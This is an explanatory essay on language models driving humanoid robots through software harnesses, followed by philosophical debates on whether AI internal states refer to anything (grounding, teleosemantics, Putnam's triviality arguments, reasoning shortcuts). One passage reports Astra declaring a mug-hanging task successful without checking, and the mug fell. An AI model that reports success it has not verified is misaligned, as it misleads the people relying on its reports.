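Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a simulated G1, the type of robot that no model could get to stand up in July. Each model controlled the robot's 29 joints and three-fingered hands, and was given the picture from a camera in the robot's head and a short statement of the goal. It worked through a coding-agent harness, which is software that lets a model write and run programs. For each task, the model first had five practice episodes in different scenes. It was then tested in ten new scenes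 with different rooms, lighting and details, and could keep only the notes and code it had written during practice.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. In 90 episodes across all models, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, so the differences between models came from how they used the robot's hands. None of the ten tasks was to get up from the floor, so these results are not directly comparable with July's failures at that.

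*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) more directly tests July's conclusion that models cannot control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. Agents had to control two simulated humanoids joint by joint in a soccer match. In 20 attempts, they had a graphics processor, a reinforcement-learning library and a worked example of training. They trained their own policy in 17 of those attempts and won four of the 20. In the other 20, they wrote walking programs by hand and won none. At least in simulation and with the right equipment, a model no longer needs a policy made by someone else, but it still seems to need a trained one.

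Speed is the limit that has changed least. Astra nearly always solved one LIBERO variant, but an episode took almost an hour. In Huang and colleagues' tests, picking up a single object took about half an hour. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks when the simulation paused while the models computed, and 17 when it kept running. When the simulation kept running, agents controlled the robot through a program in 97% of the attempts examined.

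*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is designed around the delay. It connects GPT Astra to a real G1 robot through a library of skills, such as navigating, picking something up and opening a drawer. In a kitchen new to the system, the robot cleared up and fetched medicine that was out of view, which it located using pictures stored during an earlier look around. These demonstrations show that the arrangement can work, but not how often it does.

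Leiphone's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」* describes the input each skill takes. To pick something up, the model gives a point in the current picture, with coordinates from 0 to 1000, and says which hand to use. Local software outlines the object at that point, measures its distance with two cameras, plans a grasp and a collision-free path, and keeps correcting the path as the robot moves. The software sends commands to the arms and hands 250 times a second, while the model takes seconds to make each decision. With July's cursor, the model similarly chose a place in the picture and software worked out how far away it was. The model can only combine the skills it has, so telling it to wipe a table won't work if nobody has written a skill for that.

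### Physical understanding or a usable channel

The models may have scored low in July because they didn't understand well enough how objects move and touch. Or they may have understood enough, but had no usable channel for receiving the information they needed and sending out what they had worked out. Whether success with a plate makes any internal state refer to the plate is a separate question.

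The best evidence for the second explanation comes from changing the interface without changing the model. Wu and colleagues started with GPT-6 Astra in a standard set-up and improved the set-up one step at a time, testing on 20 simulated tasks with three attempts at each.

| Change, added to those above it | Success |
|---|---|
| Starting point: 15 movement steps per decision, small images | 43.3% |
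| Eight steps per decision | 58.3% |
| Highest reasoning effort | 65.0% |
| Larger images | 83.3% |
| Option to send several actions at once | 90.0% |
| VLA proposes each action and Astra edits it | 96.7% |

Part of this rise is due to selection, since they kept whatever worked best on the same 20 tasks. The 83.3% on all 120 tasks is a fairer figure. Another system built on the same model had managed 57.1% there, so the 26-point gap can't be due to the model itself. Higher reasoning effort also changes what the model does, rather than how it connects to the robot. In July, extra reasoning had rarely helped with manipulation. Here the results were mixed, with success dropping to 51.7% at an intermediate setting before reaching 65%.

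Astra's handling of joint angles also supports the second explanation. When the interface required joint angles, Astra succeeded as often as when it could send hand positions, because it usually wrote its own inverse-kinematics code to convert hand positions into joint angles. When Wu and colleagues prohibited this, its success rate fell from 43.3% to 20%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* similarly reports a lower success rate with joint angles (9.7%) than with hand positions (15.6%). Huang and colleagues found hardly any difference (eight of ten tasks with joint angles and nine with hand positions), but their model could use computed hand positions when planning joint movements.

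Information about the robot's own body can matter as much as information about the scene. When Huang and colleagues withheld the gripper's dimensions and advice on how it makes contact, Astra completed seven of the ten tasks instead of nine and needed about three times as many decisions. In *Know Your Body*, Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a model an explicit, revisable description of how its robot's parts move, initially drawn from one recording of unrelated movement. Over 32 trials on real robots, the model completed 75% with the description and 25% without it, with no change to its weights (the numbers set by training).

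Limited information seems to explain only part of a model's failures. Wang and colleagues came close to testing this on 391 difficult tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 28% of the time when it had only the robot's sensors and one continuous attempt. Its success rate rose to 45% when it was given the exact position of every object, to 53% when it could instead reset the scene and try again, and to 68% when it had both.

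Wang and colleagues took Astra's failures at steps that needed precision, such as a tight fit or contact with a moving object, and checked how many it solved in a new run. It solved 19% with no new information, 21% with exact positions and 36% with resets. At coarser steps, such as putting something into a container, exact positions raised the figure from 14% to 34%. This suggests that much of the difficulty with coarse movements was locating objects, whereas for precise movements knowing exact positions hardly helped and the model did better when it could experiment. Resets also give more chances to get lucky, so some of that gain may not come from learning.

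The SenseTime team also saw apparent failures of understanding, which may again have come from a poor view. When Astra was hanging a mug on a peg, the handle overlapped the peg in the head camera's picture. Astra treated this as success without checking that the peg went through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. In another task, Astra failed to put a flower into a vase with a single arm because the only close camera, on the arm's wrist, couldn't see the opening. With two arms, Astra moved the free one until its camera showed the opening, and then inserted the flower.

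It is hard to decide between the explanations partly because some of the channel between a model and the world is inside the model itself. Berman and colleagues replaced the camera picture with a description written by another model. Older Claude models did better with the description, although it contained less information than the picture, while newer ones did slightly worse. The older models evidently could not extract enough from the pixels. One could call that a poor understanding of space, or a bad connection between the pixels and whatever understanding the model had.

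The interface seems to account for much of the failure at reaching, picking up and placing, since the same model did much better at these tasks when given better images, a suitable form of command and information about its body. It accounts for less of the failure at plugs, bowls and other tasks that depend on contact. It also can't explain why some models did much better than others in the same harness, as in the humanoid test. It is harder to say how much of the progress since July came from better models and how much from better harnesses, because both changed at once. Separating the two would require running July's models through November's interfaces.

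A robot's abilities can now change without new hardware or retraining of the model. Most robots today run software that engineers have adapted to one type of machine, which makes progress slow and deliberate. Isola compares the language model to a puppeteer, since a model in a data centre could operate any connected robot once a software update gave it access to the robot's sensors and actuators. Isola acknowledges that robots controlled this way still perform far below dedicated systems, and warns that hackers could exploit the same connection. Berman and colleagues conclude that safety tests should treat the model's access as part of the system, because a model tested alone will look less capable than the same model with a competent controller.

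## Whether an AI's internal states refer to anything

Even when a language model gets a robot to put a plate on a stove, a sceptic can deny that anything inside the model refers to the plate. The model's activations are just numbers, like the refrigerator's stored 6.2, which could equally have been about water. Perhaps only the people who watch the robot and read its output connect those numbers with plates.

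### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

The philosopher John Searle gave this suspicion its best-known form in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing. The person uses the rules to match the shapes and pass other shapes back. The answers are so good that the people outside believe they are writing to a native speaker, but the person understands none of the Chinese. A computer running a Chinese-speaking program also only matches and rearranges shapes, so Searle argued that running the program can't be enough for understanding.

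One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person is only a component, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules, leave the room and still not understand Chinese. Other critics proposed putting the room inside a robot, so that some slips of paper came from a camera and others moved the robot's legs. Searle answered that the person would just have more slips to process, without knowing that some came from a camera. A language model that controls a robot is in much the same position, since it receives camera images as lists of numbers like those it gets from text.

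The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad moved the problem from understanding to meaning in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He described a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never connects a word to the thing it refers to. Harnad asked how a symbol's meaning could be intrinsic to a system, rather than depending on people who interpret it from outside. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) illustrates extrinsic meaning with ants that happen to form words in the sand, which mean something only because somebody reads them.

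Harnad proposed building symbols up from sensory input. The system first keeps copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the outline of a horse. From many such copies, it learns which features separate horses from other things, and it names the category. It can then learn other names from descriptions. A system that can recognise horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from the words "striped horse" and identify the first zebra it saw. Harnad expected neural networks to learn the categories and a symbolic program to work with the names.

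A robot with a camera and a trained network comes fairly close to this design. But Coelho Mollo and Millière object that the copy of the horse's outline is also inside the machine. If it is puzzling how the word "horse" connects to horses, it is just as puzzling how the copy does. The copy's resemblance to a horse might explain the connection, but somebody would then have to explain why resemblance is enough.

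### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about models trained on text. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict how each replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a palm tree, and it knows only which signals tend to follow which.

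The argument that the story supports has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as sounds or marks, and something outside language, in particular what speakers intend to communicate.
2. A model trained on text receives only form.
3. Patterns among forms do not reveal how the forms relate to anything outside language.
4. Therefore, a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

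The octopus is meant to make the third premise plausible, since it knows all the patterns but seems to have learned nothing about coconuts. Bender and Koller also predicted that it would fail in practice, because it would have no idea what to say if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often give plausible answers to such questions, which undermines this prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore tell the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. Many readers will still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing except to the islanders, so the argument survives the failure of its prediction. Its critics mostly reject one of the premises.

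### Meaning as a place in a network

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the first premise in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that an internal state gets its meaning from its conceptual role, which is its relations to other states. On this view, part of what "Paris" means is that being in Paris implies being in France and rules out being in Germany. The view can also explain how people understand "unicorn", which refers to nothing. Text contains plenty of evidence about such relations, so a model trained on text could learn them.

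The paper defends meaning, not reference, as its title suggests. The refrigerator's 6.2 has a small conceptual role because it leads to a command, but it would have the same role if it were about water. A model has far more states and relations, which rule out many alternatives for what its states are about. Whether relations alone could ever rule out all but one is a separate dispute. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relations may be enough for words like "and", whose meaning consists in the inferences they allow, but don't think they are enough for words that stand for things.

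Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) raise a different objection in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. People's concepts have the roles they do partly because people see, touch and argue about things, so a model could reproduce the pattern of roles without reproducing the meaning. The objection has some merit, but it assumes that a concept's meaning depends on how it got its role as well as on the role itself, which conflicts with Piantadosi and Hill's view.

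### Words with a history

Several philosophers reject the second premise, that text contains only form. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that the words in a model's training text have a history of people using them to refer, so the model's input is more than bare strings. You can talk about Napoleon without having met him because your use of the name goes back through books and teachers to people who had. A model's use goes back to the same people. Steffen Koch developed a related argument in 2025 for proper names and some other terms.

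Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts this but thinks it leaves too much out. A chain of past uses may explain why "Paris" in a model's output is connected with the city, but not how the model uses the word correctly across different sentences. "The Louvre is located in Paris" and a sentence about the 2015 attacks call for different facts, and "Paris, Texas" is about a different place. Rhee proposes that reference works through a referential profile, an organised set of ways to identify something, distinguish it from its neighbours, draw inferences about it and correct mistakes.

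People's profiles of Paris differ, with one person thinking of a childhood trip and another of a map, but they can talk about the same city because their profiles overlap enough and each can correct the other. We can't inspect each other's mental images, so we judge whether others are referring to Paris by how they use the word. Rhee concludes that a language model may have a derivative kind of reference, drawn from the traces that people's profiles leave in text and held as numbers in its weights and activations. The model doesn't see or remember Paris, and Rhee doesn't suggest that it understands the word as people do.

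On Rhee's account, reference is a matter of degree and can be partly tested in conversation. A model that keeps confusing the two cities called Paris has a poor profile of both. But the octopus converses flawlessly, so by this standard it would presumably refer to coconuts too, if only derivatively. Someone who finds that absurd will think Rhee has mistaken competent use of a word for reference.

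### A function to carry information

Coelho Mollo and Millière focus on the third premise. They call their version of Harnad's question the vector grounding problem because modern networks compute with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in February 2026. It starts by distinguishing five things that researchers call grounding, and the word "dog" can illustrate all five.

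| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" with | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs | How the connection arises |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own images, sounds and movements involving dogs | How those images connect with dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" | How any of the words connect with dogs |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of "dog" | How either speaker's use connects with dogs |
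| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs, for example in a database | How the stored facts connect with dogs |

A company that advertises a chatbot "grounded in your documents" is offering epistemic grounding. Four of the five kinds of grounding connect one representation with another, so Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only the fifth, referential grounding, can get a system out of Harnad's dictionary, where symbols are defined only by other symbols. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees on this point but maintains that the vector grounding problem is still unsolved.

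Coelho Mollo and Millière's proposed solution takes two conditions from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state is about by its function. These theories developed mostly from work on animals, whose brains represented things long before anyone was there to interpret them.

One is a causal-informational link, in which the state carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fires cause it. Such links are everywhere, so the system must also use the state for the information it carries. But information alone can't account for error. In the refrigerator example, the aged sensor makes the program compute 5 °C when the vials are at 1 °C. Causally, 5.0 from that sensor goes with vials at 1 °C, and nothing about that is false. To call the number wrong, we need a reason to say that it was supposed to match the temperature.

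An internal state represents a thing if it carries information about that thing, and if selection or learning favoured the state because it did. The second condition gives the state a function. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but their function is pumping, because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping. Similarly, certain cells in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges, because evolution kept them for carrying information about edges. When an optical illusion activates these cells with no edge present, they fail at their function and so misrepresent what is there. Learning can play the same role as evolution within one lifetime.

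### How text might meet both conditions

The causal link is the easier condition for a text-trained model to meet. People see Paris and write about it, and the model learns from what they write. This link is indirect, but so are many of the links between people and the things they talk about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their statements about it still refer to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the model as one more step in a chain of testimony.

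The history is harder, since training first teaches a model to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on the text. They call this its proximate function and look for an ultimate function, whose success depends on the world. Their main candidate is the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Suppose judges compare two answers about the capital of Australia and prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" because it is true. The training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. Over many such comparisons, it strengthens internal states that help the model give true answers, and whether those answers are true depends on the world, not on text. These states can have that function even if they sometimes fail at it, as when the model later gives the wrong capital for another country, and misrepresentation requires this kind of failure.

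A weak point in this argument is that the training responds to what the judges prefer, and judges make mistakes. If they all believed that Sydney was the capital, the same procedure would strengthen the answer "Sydney". One could say, then, that the states have the function of matching the judges' beliefs about Australia rather than the facts. Where the judges are reliable, the two functions can't be told apart, and Coelho Mollo and Millière could treat the judges as another link in the chain of testimony. Their case is stronger for training that a machine can score by results, such as whether code runs, because success then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

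Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model with limited capacity can often predict better by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. Researchers found states in the network that matched the board and affected the moves it predicted. Othello is a board game with fixed pieces and strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to hold only in limited domains.

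The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training should determine whether a model's internal states have content, when models were already impressive without that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and content are separate matters, because a simple animal can have states that represent things, and a system could in principle produce remarkable text without such states.

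### Borrowed grounding

Floridi and colleagues think that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two ways of answering a question. A person consults texts and interprets them, which gives a set of propositions, P_human. Alternatively, the person prompts a model and interprets its output, which gives another set, P_AI. The model has answered soundly if

P_AI ⊆ P_human

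that is, if everything in its answer also follows from the texts the person would have consulted. Asked what photosynthesis needs, a model that lists light and carbon dioxide passes, although it has left out water. A model that adds soil fails, and Floridi and colleagues call this a hallucination.

In their diagram of the two routes, another arrow, labelled "experience", connects the person directly with the world. The model's route has no such arrow, and its last step is a person turning the output into a proposition. They conclude that the model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. It relies on connections to the world that the writers of its training text made by seeing, handling and discussing things. Some of its internal states may track features of the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière claim, but this tracking depends on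 the writers' grounding.

The diagram clarifies Floridi and colleagues' position but can't prove it, because they decided which arrows to draw. Both sides of the debate agree that a text-trained model's links to the world run through people, but they disagree about whether this prevents its internal states from referring to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it affects how the states came to have meaning, not whether they have any. A chemistry student who learned about uranium from a lecture can still refer to it. Floridi and colleagues have a reasonable answer, which is that the student has seen metals and lifted heavy things, and so brings some first-hand experience to the lecture. In a 2026 blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call a model's complete dependence on others a substantial difference from the biological case. They still don't think that reference requires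 first-hand experience.

Floridi and colleagues also argue that making a claim involves taking responsibility for it and being able to give reasons for it, and that models can do neither. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline had to pay. Their argument may be a good reason to deny that chatbots make assertions, but it is a weaker reason to deny that chatbots' internal states refer to anything. A small child can refer to milk by asking for it long before anyone would hold the child responsible for a claim about it.

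### A thermostat, a city and a robot

These views imply different answers for particular machines. The table covers the refrigerator's stored 6.2, a model trained only on text when it describes Paris, and the same model when it sends commands to a robot. Few of the authors discuss all three cases, so some of the answers are extrapolations.

| View | The refrigerator's 6.2 | A text-only model on Paris | The same model driving a robot |
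|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | No meaning | No meaning | No meaning |
| Harnad | Probably none, as it learns no categories | None of its own | Possibly, if its words come to rest on categories learned from sensors |
| Conceptual role | Hardly any | Meaning, to the extent that it has learned the right relations | The same, with a few more relations |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Plausibly refers to a temperature | Refers, after the right training | No change, unless the robot's successes train the model |
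| Floridi and colleagues | None | Borrowed | Still borrowed |
| Rhee | None, as it has no profile | Derivative reference | Derivative reference |

The refrigerator is awkward for teleosemantics because it seems to meet the theory's conditions for having content too easily. Its number carries information about temperature, the program uses the number for that reason, and the manufacturer kept the design because it worked. In a comment on the 2026 blog post, Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers choose the internal states of any industrial controller because they guide successful behaviour, and asked what the difference was. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that there may not be one. They allow that very simple systems can have content, but insist that having content doesn't imply understanding anything. McCarthy was similarly willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats, which Searle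 considered absurd.

A more serious worry is where the refrigerator's function comes from. If the 6.2 is about temperature because an engineer meant it to be, its meaning seems to depend on somebody's mind, which "intrinsic" was supposed to exclude. The distinction between how a state got its meaning and whether it has any helps here too. If everyone who knew about the refrigerator died, a reading of 5.0 with the vials at 1 °C would still be a mistake. But that seems right to me only if a function remains after the people who gave it die, and Searle would not grant that.

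The same mistake can support opposite conclusions about whether a model's internal states refer to anything. Suppose a model writes that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. Floridi and colleagues regard such errors as the inevitable result of having no access to the world, since "Paris" and "Berlin" are only token identifiers to the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the error presupposes content, because the sentence is false only by being about the tower and Berlin, and random marks in the sand couldn't be false.

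Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving a model cameras and hands does not necessarily connect its internal states to the world, although most people would expect it to and Harnad's remedy encourages that expectation. They discuss SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model broke instructions into steps and other software carried them out. The robot's successes and failures had no effect on the model's training, so in their view the robot added nothing to what the model's states referred to. A vision-language-action model is different because its training favours internal states that help it move real objects successfully.

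By this reasoning, a general-purpose model that steers a humanoid through a ready-made interface gains no new reference, however well it performs. But recent systems don't fit fully into either category. In the humanoid tests by Artificial Analysis, a model's weights stayed fixed, but it could keep notes and code from its practice episodes. If the model kept a note because following it had got a dish into a rack, the note has the kind of history that teleosemantics requires, even though nothing in the network does. Coelho Mollo and Millière recognise this difficulty in their blog post, asking whether content in such a system belongs to the base model, a planning module or the whole arrangement over time.

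Floridi and colleagues seem less settled about robots than their general conclusion suggests. They say that a system would partly solve the grounding problem if it developed its own causal connections to the world in a limited domain, and they give robots as an example. They then deny that current robots qualify, because a robot processes digital representations of sensor data and lacks a person's experience. But a person's brain also processes signals from the eyes, not the objects themselves, so the remaining difference is experience. Their verdict on robots therefore depends on whether a machine could have experience, which their diagram gives no way to determine.

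### What an observation could settle

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models with exactly the same weights, one trained in the normal way and the other untrained, with weights that match by chance. The two would give the same answers with the same activations. They hold that the first model refers to things and the second does not, because no history has given the second model's states a function, though a short period of further training would begin to supply one. On the conceptual-role view, the two models mean the same. No measurement of the models themselves could settle which view is right. Training records would distinguish the models, but that difference is relevant only to someone who already thinks that reference depends on history.

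Experiments on a network's internal states don't settle the dispute with Floridi and colleagues either. A 2025 study by Wu and colleagues (not the robotics team mentioned earlier) found components in the middle layers of models that pick up evidence from a scene and pass it to where the model predicts a word. Disabling some of these components made the predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues call this a more complex form of circumvention, not grounding, because the scene reaches the model as data and the model therefore relates one representation to another. That reply seems to apply to any finding about a computer.

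Researchers can still test narrower claims by observation. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should separate content from mere correlation, explain error, identify which internal states carry the content, and help to predict what happens when someone changes them. Researchers can use the same criteria to check a claim that a particular model is grounded. For the model that describes Paris, they could look for a state that distinguishes the French city from the Texan one, change it, and see whether the model starts describing Texas. They could also compare the model before and after its training on factual accuracy to see whether that training strengthened the state. Finding such a state would not refute Searle's position, but without one, Coelho Mollo and Millière would have little reason to say that the model refers to Paris.

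A survey by Millière and a co-author (2026) traces disputes about language models to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition, and the dispute over reference is one example. Even if a result convinced everyone that a state refers to something, it might not show what the state refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their blog post that the content of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien, because training can favour states that track whatever helps prediction, whether or not people have a word for it.

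## Whether an internal state has one correct interpretation

People who agree that a state inside a program stands for something may still disagree about what. Some philosophers have argued that such disagreements have no right answer, because another interpretation will always fit just as well. They first made this argument about programs and words, but a version of it now worries engineers who train networks to drive cars.

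### A rock that runs a program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996) explains the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. Suppose a program alternates between two states, as the refrigerator's command alternates between 0 and 1. A rock is never in exactly the same condition twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. If we label its conditions over seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇, we can define "off" as s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "on" as s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock then goes off, on, off, on, just as the program does. Other groupings of the same seven conditions match other programs.

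John Searle made a similar claim in 1992, that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), sets out the argument that the two share, which in simplified form is:

1. For every object and every program, some mapping matches the object's changes to the program's steps.
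2. An object runs a program if such a mapping exists.
3. Therefore, every object runs every program.

Putnam and Searle were attacking the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. They objected that on this theory a rock would have a mind, which they didn't believe. But their conclusion would also mean that a machine's internal states have no correct interpretation even as steps in a computation, let alone as statements about vaccines.

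Most critics reject the second premise, which philosophers call the simple mapping account. *Computation in Context* (2024) grants that the account is attractive because it covers many kinds of computer and relies only on the well-understood idea of a structure-preserving map. The critics think running a program requires more than such a map.

### What else a mapping has to get right

Chalmers mainly objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened. A program also determines what would have happened from states it never reached and, if it has inputs, after readings it never received. If the refrigerator's reading had been 7, the program would have switched the compressor on, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that. Even the steps that did occur were unreliable, since a passing truck could have shaken the rock into a condition that belongs to neither group. Chalmers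 therefore requires every step of the program, including those that never occurred, to correspond to a causal connection in the object that holds however the object got into the state.

Chalmers then found several ways around this requirement. Suppose the object contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays at whichever of many settings someone chooses. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial. Each setting can represent a different starting point, from which the clock carries the object through the states that follow. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore runs every program that takes no input.

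Inputs make this harder, because the same state must lead to different next states depending on the input. But an object with a dial and a record of all its inputs runs every program that has the same outward behaviour as the object. Chalmers's example is a machine that always outputs 0. With a dial and a record of its inputs, it also counts as running a program that checks whether each input number is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the result.

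To exclude such cases, Chalmers describes a program's state as a list of values, like the contents of a computer's memory. Each value must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies for every possible combination of values. An object could falsely appear to meet these requirements only if each region recorded the contents of all the regions at every step. With three regions, the records would triple in size at each step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original size after 100 steps.

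This removes most of the ambiguity. Shagrir distinguishes strong triviality, in which every object runs every program, from weak triviality, in which every object runs some program, perhaps one with a single state. Weak triviality is harmless, because a laptop can still run programs that a rock does not. Shagrir thinks Chalmers has gone a long way towards avoiding strong triviality, and that anyone who still believes in it needs a new proof. Some critics want another rule about which physical conditions may count as one state, and Chalmers admits it isn't obvious how to formulate it.

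Bishop objects in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that once we know which inputs a machine received, its branching program reduces to a single sequence of states, which something like Putnam's rock can match. The objection matters to whether the machine had experiences during the run, since it would be odd if they depended on events that never happened. But a clinic's staff need to know how the refrigerator will respond to readings it has not yet had, so the objection matters much less to them.

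### One gate that computes two functions

Even when a system's causal structure is completely clear, some ambiguity remains about what it computes. In *The indeterminacy of computation* (2021), Fresco, Copeland and Wolf describe an electronic gate with two inputs. Its output is a high voltage (1.0 to 1.5 volts) if both inputs are high, and otherwise a low one (0.2 to 0.7 volts). The gate computes AND if high means "true", but OR if low means "true", since its output is then true when at least one input is true. Both labellings fit the gate's physical behaviour equally well.

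The devices connected to the gate can favour one label. If its inputs come from two touch sensors that go high when pressed, and its output goes to a robot arm that moves on a high voltage, the arm moves only when somebody presses both sensors. If the same gate is connected to sensors that go low when pressed and an arm that moves on a low voltage, pressing either sensor is enough. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* discusses a similar case, also with two sensors and an arm, that Shagrir uses to argue that what a system computes sometimes depends on what its states are about.

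Some circuits avoid the problem because exchanging "true" and "false" everywhere leaves their function unchanged. For example, a circuit that takes a majority vote among three sensors still computes a majority after the exchange. However, the vote could still be on whether the vials are too warm or on whether they are too cold.

*On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* distinguishes how to group physical conditions into states from how to interpret those states. Chalmers's requirements are mainly about grouping. The refrigerator program could equally well control a water tank, so these requirements can't determine whether its 6.2 is about temperature.

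### Reshuffling what words refer to

Another of Putnam's arguments concerns what words refer to. In *The Model-Theoretic Argument* (PhilPapers), the philosopher Tim Button summarises the simplest version, in which the word "cat" might apply to cherries without anyone noticing.

It works because the reshuffling is systematic. Suppose a shelf holds three vials, A, B and C, of which A and B are cold and C is warm. Now reinterpret the names so that "A" refers to B, "B" to C and "C" to A. Shift the other words in the same way, so that "cold" applies to B and C, and "warm" applies to A. The sentence "A is cold" is now about B, which is one of the things that "cold" applies to, so it is still true. "C is warm" is now about A and is true as well. In general, if π is the reshuffling, a is any object and P is the set of things a word applies to,

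a is in P exactly when π(a) is in π(P)

No sentence changes from true to false, although "cold" now applies to a warm vial.

Putnam also had to assume that nothing fixes what words refer to except which sentences people accept and when. The philosopher Jody Azzouni points out that Putnam always discussed the possible constraints before presenting the argument. A theoretical constraint is a set of sentences that must come out true, and the reshuffling keeps them all true. An operational constraint connects sentences with observations, for example by requiring people to accept "A is cold" when a thermometer beside A reads low. The reshuffling satisfies this too, because people still accept the same sentences on the same occasions. Putnam also extended the method so that every sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation, so asking what would have been true in other circumstances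 doesn't fix what words refer to either.

One reply is that "A" refers to vial A because vial A causes people to use the name. Putnam answered that "reference depends on causes" is just another sentence, which a suitable reinterpretation of "causes" will make true. David Lewis mocked this kind of move in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) by imagining a theorist who tells a critic that their counterexample rests on a misunderstanding, because the theorist intended the words to have a meaning that allows no counterexamples. Lewis held that a constraint on reference has to hold, but that nobody has to state it. Likewise, the wire from the sensor limits what the chip responds to, whatever anyone means by "wire".

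Bas van Fraassen pointed out in a 1997 article, also called *Putnam's Paradox*, that the argument depends on assuming that nothing fixes what words mean. His example is a language whose only descriptive word is "water", and a theory in that language which implies that infinitely many things are water. If the world contains only finitely many water molecules, and so only finitely many samples of water, the theory is false whenever "water" means water. Putnam can make it true only by insisting that nothing fixes the word's meaning. The argument therefore shows that true sentences alone don't determine reference, but it can't show that nothing else does. Putnam didn't accept that reference is so indeterminate either, and used the argument against a form of realism that seemed to imply it.

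For machines, the argument is strongest when the only constraint on a system's internal processing is that it produce correct outputs. Many networks learn under roughly that condition.

### A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reviews the resulting failures, which researchers call reasoning shortcuts. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a trained network with written rules. In the paper's driving example, the network detects whether a camera image contains a red light and whether it contains a pedestrian, and a rule makes the car stop if either is detected. The training data record only whether the car should stop, so the network has to learn the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian" without labels for them.

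Suppose the network learns the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian" the wrong way round. The car still drives perfectly, because it stops for either one. Then the manufacturer reuses the network with a new emergency rule that lets the car pass a red light but still makes it stop for pedestrians.

| In the scene | Network's report, with concepts swapped | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule, correct concepts | Emergency rule, swapped concepts |
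|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | "Pedestrian" | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | "Red light" | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

In the third row, the car drives into the pedestrian.

Swapping the two concepts is only one of many errors that leave the driving perfect. When neither thing is present, the network has to report neither, or the car would stop unnecessarily. In each of the other three scenes, the network only has to report at least one of the two things, which it can do in three ways. So there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of using the two concepts that give perfect driving, and only one of them is correct.

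According to Marconato and colleagues, whether training can avoid such shortcuts depends on four things: the rules, the scenes in the training data, the kinds of function the network can learn, and the loss, which is the score that training is meant to reduce. The count of 27 shows how each can matter.

| Change to the example | Ways to fit the training data |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Rules: the car must respond differently to each of the four scenes | 1 |
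| Coverage: no training scene has a pedestrian without a red light | 36 |
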